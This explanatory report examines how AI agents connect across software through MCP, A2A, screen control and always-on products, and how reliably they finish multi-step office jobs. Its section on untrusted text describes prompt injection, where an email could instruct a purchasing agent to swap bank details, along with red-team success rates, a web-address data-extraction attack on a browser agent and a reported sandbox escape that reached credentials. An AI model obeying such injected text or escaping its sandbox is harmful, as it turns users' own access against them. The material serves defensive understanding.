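# Are integrated, collaborative AI systems already emerging in real-world work?

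## What separates a connected AI system from an isolated tool

Companies that sell artificial intelligence, and many people who write about it, say that AI began as separate tools, each answering questions or producing text in its own window. They say it is now turning into systems that work across many programs, coordinate with people and other AI systems, and help with higher-level decisions. This claim matters for how organisations arrange work, what they buy and what governments regulate. However, it combines several features that can occur separately. An AI system can have access to twenty programs and still do nothing until a person gives the order, and two AI systems can exchange messages all day while serving opposed interests.

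### The basic terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, put such a model behind a chat window. In that form it was an isolated tool, meaning an AI program that works inside one application and leaves a person to carry the results elsewhere. Someone who asked it for a letter had to copy the letter into an email program and send it.

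With tool calls, people have to carry less information between the model and other programs themselves. A tool call is a structured request from a model for a program to do something, such as search a file or send an email. The developer gives the model a list of tools and describes what each one does and what inputs it needs. When the model's output contains a request in the right form, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. A connector is the software link that lets the model read from or act in another program. Since late 2024, common protocols have made connectors easier to build.

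An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions, taking them through software and reading the results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers first published in December 2024, describes the typical design as a model using tools in a loop. The guide contrasts this with systems in which programmers set the path in advance. A workflow is a series of dependent tasks that together produce one result, often across several programs and people. A workflow is fixed if people set the order of its steps in advance, even if a model carries out some of them.

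A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share files while working. Often one agent or program, the orchestrator, splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Anthropic lists the orchestrator pattern as a workflow, but it also resembles an agent because the central model works out the subtasks as it goes.

Nobody has settled the word "agent" either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in research or industry. They quote OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", beside Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own process. A fixed workflow that settles a complaint unaided could pass the first test and would fail the second. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 products available at the end of 2025, set a stricter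 bar. A product had to:

- work with little oversight;
- pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own;
- be able to change things outside the conversation;
- cope with loosely worded instructions.

Staufer and colleagues also left out agents built for a single field, so a system that only handled refunds would not have qualified. Counts of "agents" from different sources therefore often cover different things. Staufer and colleagues add that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

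### One refund request, four arrangements

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a 60-euro lamp arrived with a cracked shade, and asks for a refund. The shop runs an order system, a payment system and an email program. A separate courier company delivered the lamp.

In the simplest arrangement, the shop offers a chatbot that explains the refund policy. The customer learns that damaged goods qualify within 30 days and that the shop wants a photograph. People do everything after that, including deciding each next step and copying the order number from screen to screen. The customer fills in a form, and a clerk looks up the order, checks the photograph, types the amount into the payment system and writes a confirmation. A more capable chatbot would explain the policy better, but the clerk would have just as much to do.

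In a fixed workflow, code takes over the work of moving information between steps, in an order programmers set in advance. For example, a model reads a customer's message and labels it a refund request. Ordinary code then finds the order, checks the date, pays out if the sum is under 100 euros and sends a standard email. Larger sums go to a clerk. Anthropic gives a nearly identical case as an example of "routing", in which a model or an older kind of classifier sorts incoming messages and each kind follows its own path. This makes the workflow predictable, but because the model assigns only one label, the workflow can't fully handle a message that both reports a broken lamp and asks the shop to send a second parcel to a new address.

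With a single agent, the shop delegates the job instead of asking for advice. It tells the agent to settle the complaint within the policy and gives it tools for the order, payment and email systems. The agent may look up the order, find that the customer bought two lamps, write to ask which one broke, read the reply, refund one lamp and close the ticket. Nobody specified this sequence in advance. The model chooses each step after reading the result of the last, and the order number passes between programs through the text the model is working from.

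Customer support is one of two areas in which Anthropic found agents especially promising, and issuing refunds is among the actions it lists. As evidence, it notes that several companies charge only for cases their agents resolve. This pricing shows that the sellers are confident, but it is weaker evidence of how often the agents are right. Anthropic also warns that errors can compound. An agent that opens the wrong order will refund the wrong sum and then write an email confirming it. Developers can limit the damage by capping the number of steps or requiring a clerk to approve the payment. With that approval step, the agent still decides the order of work, and the clerk decides only whether the payment goes through.

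The fourth arrangement brings in the courier. The lamp broke in transit, so the shop's agent sends a claim with the parcel number and the photograph to the courier's agent. That agent checks the delivery scans, asks how the shop packed the lamp and offers 40 euros. Each agent chooses its own next step, and nobody directs the whole exchange. The companies share information only through messages that one side sends and the other accepts.

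The two agents also have different principals, meaning the people or organisations they act for. If the shop had only divided its own work among an order agent, a payment agent and an orchestrator, all three would have acted for the shop. When agents belong to different companies, it is easy to lose track of which agent acts for whom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. By that definition, the shop's agent is the user of the courier's agent, even though the courier's agent acts for the courier.

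The shop's agent and the courier's agent are coordinating, which means managing the dependencies between activities, such as their order, shared resources and parts that must match. Here, the claim has to come before the payment, and both sides must be referring to the same parcel. Collaboration is coordination in which the parties also share a goal, adjust to each other and help each other meet it, a standard discussed in philosophy. Because the shop wants full compensation and the courier would like to pay little, their agents could coordinate well while hardly collaborating.

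### Reach, autonomy and relation to others

The progression through these four arrangements combines three separate changes: in how many systems the AI reaches, how far it acts without a person, and how it relates to the people and agents around it.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from reach. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treat reach, the range of tools it can use, as part of a separate property called agency. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator still has high autonomy because it runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums unsupervised. Another agent may have many tools but little autonomy because it constantly stops to ask its user for feedback.

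In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) grade an AI system's reach by what it can do to the systems it connects to. The lowest level is a model that only reasons over text it receives. The levels above it are using safe local tools, reading outside sources, making changes that are easy to undo, and making changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. An agent that can send money from a single account ranks above one that reads forty databases, so the number of connected systems is a poor measure of reach. Safin and Balta argue that who authorises an action doesn't affect how reversible it is, so a clerk's approval doesn't make a refund easier to recover.

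Two of their illustrations combine authority and autonomy in opposite ways. A "Supertool" can update official records or send formal notices, but a person triggers every step. An "Autonomous Monitor" continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal page, but it cannot alter any record.

The third scale, how closely a person and a system adjust to each other, also varies independently of the other two. A novelist and a language model can pass a chapter back and forth for weeks, each responding to the other's changes. They work together closely even though the model has access to only one program and the novelist approves every change. An agent that reconciles accounts across a dozen systems overnight has wide reach and high autonomy, but no one to adjust to as it works.

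Safin and Balta question how independent the scales are in practice. They argue that reach and autonomy constrain each other, because the further an agent acts alone, the fewer chances a person has to catch its mistakes, so its powers should shrink to what it can handle unaided. They support this with reasoning and two worked examples from public administration, and present their curves as a sketch rather than a formal relationship. This is sensible design advice, but companies do not always follow it. Staufer and colleagues rated Comet, Perplexity's web browser agent, among the most autonomous products in their survey. Once a user started it, it could act across the open web without stopping for approval. They found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet, and in 2025 security researchers showed that an attacker could use crafted web addresses to extract data from services connected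 to it.

### Two scales of autonomy, two meanings of "collaborator"

Graded scales of automation long predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting company-built agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation later brought the idea into regulation. Two schemes have shaped discussion of present-day AI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the earlier one in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), as part of a larger attempt to grade progress toward artificial general intelligence. Feng and colleagues published theirs two years later.

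| Level | Morris and colleagues: what the AI is | Feng and colleagues: what the user is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI; a person does everything | No such level |
| 1 | Tool: automates minor subtasks under full human control | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent when needed |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantive work, but only when a person asks | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent and can take over |
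| 3 | Collaborator: works as an equal, with goals and tasks settled interactively | Consultant: gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Expert: drives the work while a person guides or does subtasks | Approver: steps in for blockers and consequential actions |
| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Observer: watches, with an emergency off switch |

The earlier scheme is now dated. In 2023 it reserved the word "agent" for the top level, gave autonomous personal assistants as the example and marked them as not yet possible. Today the word covers systems at every level of the later scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, classifies the cognitive abilities that a general system would have to match. One idea from 2023 that has lasted well is Morris and colleagues' view that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without determining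 which one people should use. A lower level, they held, may suit a task better even when a higher one is available.

Feng and colleagues base their scheme on that idea. They take one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, and ask it to explain the economic effects of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They then change only the user's role. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests searches and summarises whatever the user opens. When the user is a collaborator, the two divide a shared plan; the user keeps the data analysis, edits the agent's writing freely and can take over any task. A consultant can comment and request changes but cannot take control. An approver hears from the agent when it needs a password or a sign-off. An observer receives a finished report and can intervene only by switching the agent off. The agent's capability is the same in all five roles,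 so the differences in autonomy come from the developer's decisions.

The proposed test fits this view less well. The evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes a set threshold. The agent's level is set by the least help it needs to pass. This measure depends heavily on capability, so a very able agent whose developer requires it to ask permission at every turn could be rated more autonomous than it was designed to be.

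Actual products rarely sit at one level. Staufer and colleagues applied the Feng scheme to the 30 products they studied and found that ChatGPT's single interface ranged from answering questions at level 1 to acting autonomously on websites at level 4, so a user might not foresee which requests would have consequences outside the chat. With tools that companies use to build their own agents, staff designed the agent step by step with AI help at levels 1 and 2, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. The researchers based these ratings on public documents, demonstrations and some correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved.

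The two scales use the word "collaborator" differently. Morris and colleagues apply it to the AI, treat the relation as one between equals and place it in the middle of their scale. Their examples are a chess player who trains against a program and a person who chats for entertainment with an AI-generated character. Feng and colleagues apply it to the user, place it one level lower and require particular controls, including a shared view of progress and the power to hand work over in both directions. The user can override the agent at any moment, so the two are hardly equals. Chatting with an invented character would not obviously qualify under this definition, since there is no task to divide. Neither level guarantees collaboration in the fuller sense of a shared goal and mutual help. A company that advertises a "collaborative" agent might mean either of these things, or something else.

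### Company accounts of coming eras

Vendors tend to present the same terms as stages that AI will move through over time. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), OpenAI had circulated five levels internally: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and, at the top, AI that can do the work of an organisation. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) describes three phases, in which AI first assists, then joins teams as "digital colleagues" that take on specific tasks on people's instructions, and finally runs whole business processes while people set the direction. Microsoft expected every organisation to be on this path within two to five years. *Assistant, collaborator, fully autonomous*, written by Dutta and Stryker for IBM, gives more exact dates: assistance until 2026, "smart collaboration" in 2027 and 2028, and nearly full autonomy from 2029.

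Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to technology buyers and vendors, forecast in August 2025 that agents in business applications would develop in five stages. It predicted that 40 percent of these applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent. "Collaborative" agents, meaning agents with different skills combined inside one application, would follow in 2027, and networks of agents would span several applications in 2028. Collaboration in this sense happens among programs and need not involve a person. IBM's collaborative era also has agents exchanging data across software platforms, but people still make the critical decisions.

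These are forecasts, and most come from firms that profit if customers believe them. The IBM article ends by inviting readers to explore the company's own agent-building product. Gartner told software executives that they had three to six months to settle an agent strategy or risk falling behind, while warning in the same release against "agentwashing", or passing off simple assistants as agents. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people who lead IT applications at organisations with at least 250 employees. The results give some idea of how far practice was from the forecasts at that time. Three quarters were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already done so, but only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight.

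The eras also share a weakness that better dates would not fix. Each rests on the assumption that reach, autonomy and collaboration rise together, so that progress on one counts as evidence of progress on the others, and none includes a test for whether a transition has happened. Microsoft partly acknowledges the problem when it says that many organisations will be in all three of its phases at once. The shop could be too, with a chatbot on its website, an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve and another that settles small courier claims overnight.

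## How an AI system works across separate software

Different companies built the online shop's order, payment and email programs, and the refund agent had to use all three. Integration means that one AI system reads and acts in separately built programs and keeps track of the job across them. By this definition, a search assistant that reads forty company databases but changes nothing in them is not integrated. Neither is an agent that can open both the inbox and the accounts but needs its user to tell it again in each one which invoice the job concerns. The definition sets no minimum for autonomy, so a fixed workflow can meet it.

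Some products are borderline cases of AI working across separate software. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company's add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint began sharing one conversation in March 2026, so that Claude, its AI model, could draw on work in a spreadsheet while building slides. Microsoft makes both programs and designed them to exchange charts and tables, which makes Claude's task easier. Copying a price from a supplier's email into accounting software made by another company is harder, because the two programs may record the supplier under different names.

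*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out digital work, divides an agent into a model and a harness. The model proposes the next action. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which supplies it with information, carries out its actions and handles errors. Both operate in a workspace of files, records and messages that other people may change while the agent works. The harness can reach that workspace through a connector, a program's on-screen interface or another agent.

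### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each pairing of a model and a program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets the maker of a program write one connector that any compatible AI application can use.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as Claude's desktop app. A server is a program that offers the functions of another system, such as a calendar or database, and can run on the user's machine or elsewhere. The host runs a separate client to handle the connection to each server.

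An exchange usually starts when the client requests a list of tools from a server. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies its inputs. In the documentation's example, a weather tool requires a location and accepts an optional choice of units. The host combines the lists from all its servers and sends the result to the model with the user's request.

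The model then makes a tool call, giving the tool's exact name and a value for each input, such as "San Francisco" and "imperial". The host passes the call to the server that offers the tool. The server returns a result, in this case 68°F and partly cloudy skies, and the host adds it to the conversation. Because the model chooses tools based on their descriptions, a badly worded description can lead it to the wrong tool even when every connection works.

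The model can recover from some failed calls more easily than others. If an input is wrong, such as a date in the wrong format, the server reports the problem in the result, and the model can correct the date and try again. A malformed request produces a lower-level error, which models are less likely to be able to fix, according to the Model Context Protocol specification.

A revision dated 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless, which means that every request carries all the information the server needs to process it. Model Context Protocol (2026) said in its release candidate announcement that an operator can therefore spread requests over many identical copies of a server without sending each user back to the same copy. The model has more to keep track of, because a server that must keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model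 has to repeat in each later call. For slow jobs, an optional extension lets the server return a similar identifier, which the client can use to check progress and collect the result later.

MCP standardises this exchange but leaves the rest to developers. It does not define a common vocabulary for programs, so "customer" can mean a person in one and a company in another. It also cannot guarantee that a server describes its tools accurately. A server could label a tool that deletes files as harmless, so under the specification, clients must treat such labels as unreliable unless they trust the server.

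Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, a fourfold rise during the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the download figure is good evidence that developers have adopted MCP but doesn't reliably show how much work passes through it.

### Operating a program through its screen

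Many programs have no connector. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives internal dashboards, older systems and suppliers' portals as examples. An agent can still use these programs much as a person does. The harness gives the model the text of a page or a picture of the screen, and the model outputs an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. The harness then performs the action and returns the changed screen. This repeats until the job is done or the agent gets stuck.

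Claude in Chrome, which Anthropic moved from beta to general release in August 2026, works in the user's own browser with the accounts the user has already signed in to. At the same time, the company released a separate browser for Cowork, its agent for office tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, this browser cannot see the user's tabs or passwords. Users bring their logins over site by site, and the software leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chooses to include them. Claude can also control a whole desktop. VentureBeat described the preview of this feature in March 2026 as letting Claude click buttons, open applications and type into fields on a Mac while its owner was away from the desk.

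By controlling the screen, Claude can use almost any software a person can, but it tries a connector first when one exists, as Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* reported. A connector returns a labelled value or a named error, while an agent reading a web page has to infer from what the designer chose to show whether a payment went through. A redesign or an unexpected pop-up can also break a screen-based routine that worked the day before. Access through the screen is harder to limit too, because an agent in a signed-in browser can press every button its user could press, whereas a connector can offer a tool that only reads invoices. When screen control launched in March, Anthropic advised people not to use it with sensitive information.

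### Agent2Agent

An agent can use a program as a tool through a connector or a screen. It can delegate work to another agent, often one that belongs to a different company, through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The foundation's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), explains how version 1.0 works.

In the damaged lamp example, the courier publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its website that describes what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The shop's agent fetches the card and sends a message with the claim and the photograph. The courier's agent can reply at once or open a task, which has an identifier and a state, such as "working". If it needs to know how the shop packed the lamp, it sets the state to "input required" and waits. When it finishes, it marks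 the task "completed" and attaches the offer of 40 euros as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's result.

The shop's agent can follow the task by asking repeatedly, by holding a connection open or by giving the courier a web address for updates. By default, the original call waits until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers this default sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, which may outlast the connection's time limit.

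Under A2A, the shop's agent cannot see the courier agent's tools, memory or plans. This privacy lets firms with opposed interests deal with each other, but the shop has to take a good deal on trust. The courier writes its own card, and Ghumare compares the sample requests on such cards to "product copy". The status "completed" means only that the courier's agent has marked the task as finished. A2A has no state for a disputed result, and a task that has ended accepts no further messages, so the shop's agent would have to open a new task to contest the 40 euros.

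Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, though an organisation can support it without using it. He also warns that nearly everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. An agent built for the previous version cannot communicate with one that accepts only version 1.0.

### What carries a job over time

A language model begins each call with only the text that the harness gives it, so it can continue work from one day to the next only if other software keeps records.

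In these products, memory is a set of notes that the model can read and revise. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's daily memory summary with separate entries that Claude updates during conversations, and in August it let users edit or delete each one. When a long conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, Claude's software summarises the earlier messages, and the summary can leave out details that a later step needs, such as an order number.

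Skills are saved instructions for how the model should do a particular kind of work. Willison's *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* describes a skill as a text file, sometimes with extra documents and ready-made scripts, which the model loads only when the task calls for it. Anthropic's *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* explains that MCP gives Claude access to a system, while a skill provides instructions for using that access. For example, a purchasing skill might include a rule that any order above 1,000 euros needs two quotes. The model treats this rule as guidance and can overlook it, so a firm that needs it to hold every time has to build it into the accounting system.

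The system also needs a way to start the agent when nobody is typing. By November 2025, Claude in Chrome could repeat browser tasks on a schedule. Cowork gained scheduled tasks in February 2026, and since July it has been able to run them while the user's devices are off. An event such as a new message can also start a run. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends on delivery from responsibilities that stay open through approvals and later events. When a responsibility stays open, the agent has to keep its records during each wait and work out what remains to be done.

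An agent usually inherits its permissions from the person it works for. In the setup Anthropic describes for companies, an administrator authorises a connector once, and employees get access through their existing groups in the company's identity system. Administrators can also limit access tool by tool within a connector. Inherited permissions are convenient, but companies set them with human habits in mind. An agent could read every contract an employee has access to in an afternoon, which the employee is unlikely to do.

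### One purchase, call by call

Suppose a dental clinic's manager tells an agent to order the gloves a supplier has quoted for, at the price in the clinic's contract. The supplier has offered 200 boxes by email at 6.40 euros each, but the contract price is 5.90. The clinic's email, contract store and accounting system each have a connector, and the job takes at least six calls.

| Call | What should return | How it can fail |
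|---|---|---|
| Search email for the quote | 200 boxes at 6.40 euros | An older quote comes up first, or the price is in an attachment the tool can't read |
| Search the contract store for the supplier | Contract C-77 | The store lists the supplier under its parent company |
| Read contract C-77 | A price of 5.90 euros | A separate amendment has changed the price |
| Find the supplier in the accounting system | Supplier number 4021 | Two suppliers have nearly the same name |
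| Create the purchase order | Order 9316, for 1,180 euros | The connection drops after the system has created the order |
| Email the order to the supplier | Confirmation that the message left | The agent uses an outdated address |

None of the three programs has all the records for the job. The contract store has no order numbers and the accounting system doesn't have the quote, so the model links them by keeping C-77, 4021 and 9316 in its text from one step to the next.

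Failures that produce an error message are easier to handle. If the agent enters the delivery date in the wrong format, the accounting system rejects it and the agent corrects it. But a search that finds no contract still counts as a successful search. The agent might conclude that the clinic has no contract with this supplier and order at the quoted price. The clinic would then pay an extra 100 euros, and no error message would appear.

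A dropped connection also leaves the agent unable to tell whether the order exists. If it repeats the call, the clinic may receive 400 boxes. It is safer to look for a matching order before trying again. AndroidWorld, a benchmark for phone-using agents that Xu and colleagues discuss, similarly counts a text message as sent only if the message appears in the phone's own database. In the clinic's case, the agent would read order 9316 back from the accounting system before telling the manager that the gloves are on the way.

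An approval step before the order goes out helps if the manager can see what they are approving. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before calling it. A prompt showing "200 boxes, 6.40 euros, no contract found" gives the manager a fair chance of catching the wrong price, which a bare request to create a purchase order would hide.

Two days later, the supplier writes that only 150 boxes are in stock. An incoming message or a scheduled check has to restart the agent, which must then match the reply to order 9316 using its notes or a new search. If the accounting system had no connector, the agent would have to change the order through the browser and read the result from the page. If the supplier had its own agent, the two agents could handle the stock question as an A2A task that pauses until the clinic decides.

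Vendors already sell products for this kind of work. Anthropic's *Articles* (2026) lists a package for manufacturers, released in November 2026, with 17 skills and four connectors. The package is for drafting quotes, quality reports and supplier requests from the systems a firm already runs. Drafting is less ambitious than completing the purchase, and it leaves out the calls in the table that commit money.

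### Agents that continue while the user is away

In 2026 several companies combined these parts into personal work agents that check a user's applications without waiting for a request. OpenAI moved in this direction in April with agents for teams. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) says they can keep working in the cloud within the organisation's permissions. On 29 September OpenAI announced Dots, personal agents that run continuously. Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. Between assignments a Dot looks for useful work through read-only connections, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), and users decide which actions it may take alone, which need approval and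 which it may never take.

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. The user writes or speaks to Duet in one continuing conversation. Duet sends a morning summary drawn from email, calendar and other applications, flags items that seem to need attention, and takes on larger jobs such as financial forecasts. International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that Duet runs on its own cloud computer, brings over the memory, skills and connections from the user's Claude account, and uses a web browser for sites that have no connector. "Always-on" is a loose description, because Duet checks accounts every few hours and can miss updates in between, as Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* noted.

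Duet asks for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. It is not allowed to trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user agrees. Only the user can mark a task as complete, even after Duet reports that it has finished. For the clinic's purchase, Duet could find the quote and prepare the order, but the manager would have to approve the email to the supplier.

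Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reported more than 6,000 available connectors. That count covers Anthropic's whole marketplace, including plugins, so comparing it with July's 950 MCP servers would exaggerate the growth. It also measures only what Duet can connect to, not how often Duet picks the right invoice. The launch coverage mostly repeated Anthropic's account. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent manages work across thousands of connected apps*, for example, presented its list of features as the company's promises.

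The limits Anthropic announced are more informative, since a seller has little reason to invent them. Duet can misjudge what is urgent and is weaker at personal errands such as booking tickets. At launch it was available only through a waitlist to American subscribers on two individual plans. It had no version for companies and no connector for Microsoft 365, so the many offices that run on Outlook could not use it. Users could not watch it work in its browser or take over the browser themselves.

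### Untrusted text and real permissions

The clinic's agent reads email and can create orders, and anyone can send the clinic an email. This exposes it to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, message or document to make an agent act against its user's wishes. The attack works because the manager's request and the supplier's email both reach the model as text, and the model can mistake text in the email for the manager's instructions. A quote might contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, to replace the supplier's bank details. The agent could make that change because it is connected to the clinic's records, whereas an isolated chatbot would only give a bad answer.

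Each new connection can expose an AI system to text that outsiders may have written and give it a capability that they would like to use. That text includes skills and tool descriptions from other companies. In August 2026, Anthropic began offering business customers automatic scans of third-party skills for malicious content.

The software meant to contain an agent can also fail. TNW (2026) reported that Cowork could escape its virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate it from the rest of the system, and read login credentials on the user's Mac. No credentials are known to have been stolen this way, but the flaw shows why a company should consider what an agent could reach if its barriers failed, as well as what it has permission to reach.

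Anthropic uses three defences against prompt injection in Claude in Chrome. It trains its models on a growing library of attacks. Small detectors called probes scan the text each tool call returns and flag suspicious passages for the model. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match.

The company has tested these defences with attacks from professional red-teamers, who look for weaknesses by acting as attackers. Without added safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 3.8 percent of the time against Opus 5 (July 2026). The best safeguards available in November 2025 lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7 percent. With the current probes and classifier, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against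 Fable 5. Anthropic rated all of those successful attacks as low in severity.

This is a large improvement, though it was measured by Anthropic, which sells the product. The new result of zero covers only the attacks that Anthropic's testers tried, and real attackers can keep trying new ones. On an earlier test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 even without the probes and classifier. Anthropic retired that test as too easy, and stronger attacks then succeeded 3.8 percent of the time.

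Other defences limit the damage even when the model fails to recognise an attack. A Dot's background research cannot send anything because its connections are read-only. Duet pays with a virtual card, so the user's real card details stay hidden, and it never sees passwords directly. Companies can restrict Claude in Chrome to approved websites. These limits also make a connected agent less useful.

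Requiring a person's approval has the same drawback, and firms are now relaxing the requirement. Under the MCP specification, a human should always be able to refuse a tool call. Claude in Chrome used to ask before every action. Since August 2026, it has by default approved actions that its classifier labels safe, though users can turn this off. People no longer have to approve dozens of harmless clicks, which they might soon do without looking, but the classifier is now the last check on many actions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards cannot eliminate the risk and recommends starting with sites the user trusts. The clinic can follow that advice only in part, because a purchasing agent has to read what outsiders send.

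## How reliably AI systems finish long tasks across applications

The dental clinic's agent can attempt the purchase because it has access to the email, contract and accounting systems. The manager needs a single order for 200 boxes, at 5.90 euros, with the right supplier, which takes six correct calls in a row. If the agent confuses two suppliers with nearly the same name, the purchase fails even if every other step is correct. Connecting an agent to more programs lets it attempt more jobs but also adds places where a job can go wrong.

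### How small error rates add up

If a job requires n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 20-step job only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

| Share of steps that succeed | 6-step job | 20-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 0.6% |
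| 99% | 94% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Checking can make up for a fairly high error rate. If checks catch and repair nine errors in ten, the error rate per step drops from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the 20-step job succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If they repair only half the errors, the job succeeds about 60 percent of the time.

Repairing errors along the way helps to explain how AI systems finish some extremely long jobs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can verify line by line. In another Anthropic experiment, described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 coordinated more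 than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. Without repairs, even a tiny error rate would have ruined either job. But a proof checker rejects a faulty line at once, and when an operating system won't start, its maker knows to look for a fault. Office work seldom has such exact checks. For example, if an amendment in a colleague's inbox has replaced the price in a clinic's contract, no software test will detect the change.

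The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, but they often don't. If the agent opens the wrong contract, the price will be wrong even if every later call runs perfectly. Jobs also differ in difficulty. If an agent makes no errors on the easy half of its jobs and gets 90 percent of the steps right on the hard half, it still averages 95 percent per step. But it finishes all of the easy 20-step jobs and 12 percent of the hard ones, or 56 percent overall instead of 36 percent. A manager who knew only the average couldn't tell which jobs were safe to hand over.

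Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI had models act as customer support agents on 150 tasks in the company's simulated online shop for computer parts. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* reports that failures clustered by how capable the model was. Weaker models often gave tools the wrong inputs, while stronger models mostly used the tools correctly but missed what a message implied. GPT-5, for example, did not mark a refund request as a return even though the customer mentioned that the package had arrived. Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs", and concluded from the empty result that the shop did not carry those graphics cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched another way.

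The best model in that study, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of the tasks in December 2025. Newer models have scored higher, but the clustering still matters when one copy of a model checks another's work. If the first copy accepts an empty search result without question, the second may too, and the nine-in-ten repair rate would then be too high.

### Tests of office and freelance work

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop software, from office programs to system utilities. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, the test's successor. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol roughly 75.

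These scores include partial credit, so Astra's 72.6 percent is not the share of tasks it finished. If each step earned equal credit, an agent that completed five of the clinic's six calls would score 83 percent, even if the missing call was the one that sent the order. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access, which excludes live websites such as a supplier's portal.

AutomationBench is closer to the clinic's purchase. It simulates office tasks that take several steps and span several applications, according to Fame Systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users*. In September, GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI's comparison with 41.4 percent, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 31.4 percent and Fable 5 at 17.4 percent. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9 percent and Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4 percent, Hindustan Times reported. Fable's score had nearly tripled over two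 upgrades. Even the leading score is far below what a company would want before letting an agent work on its accounts unsupervised.

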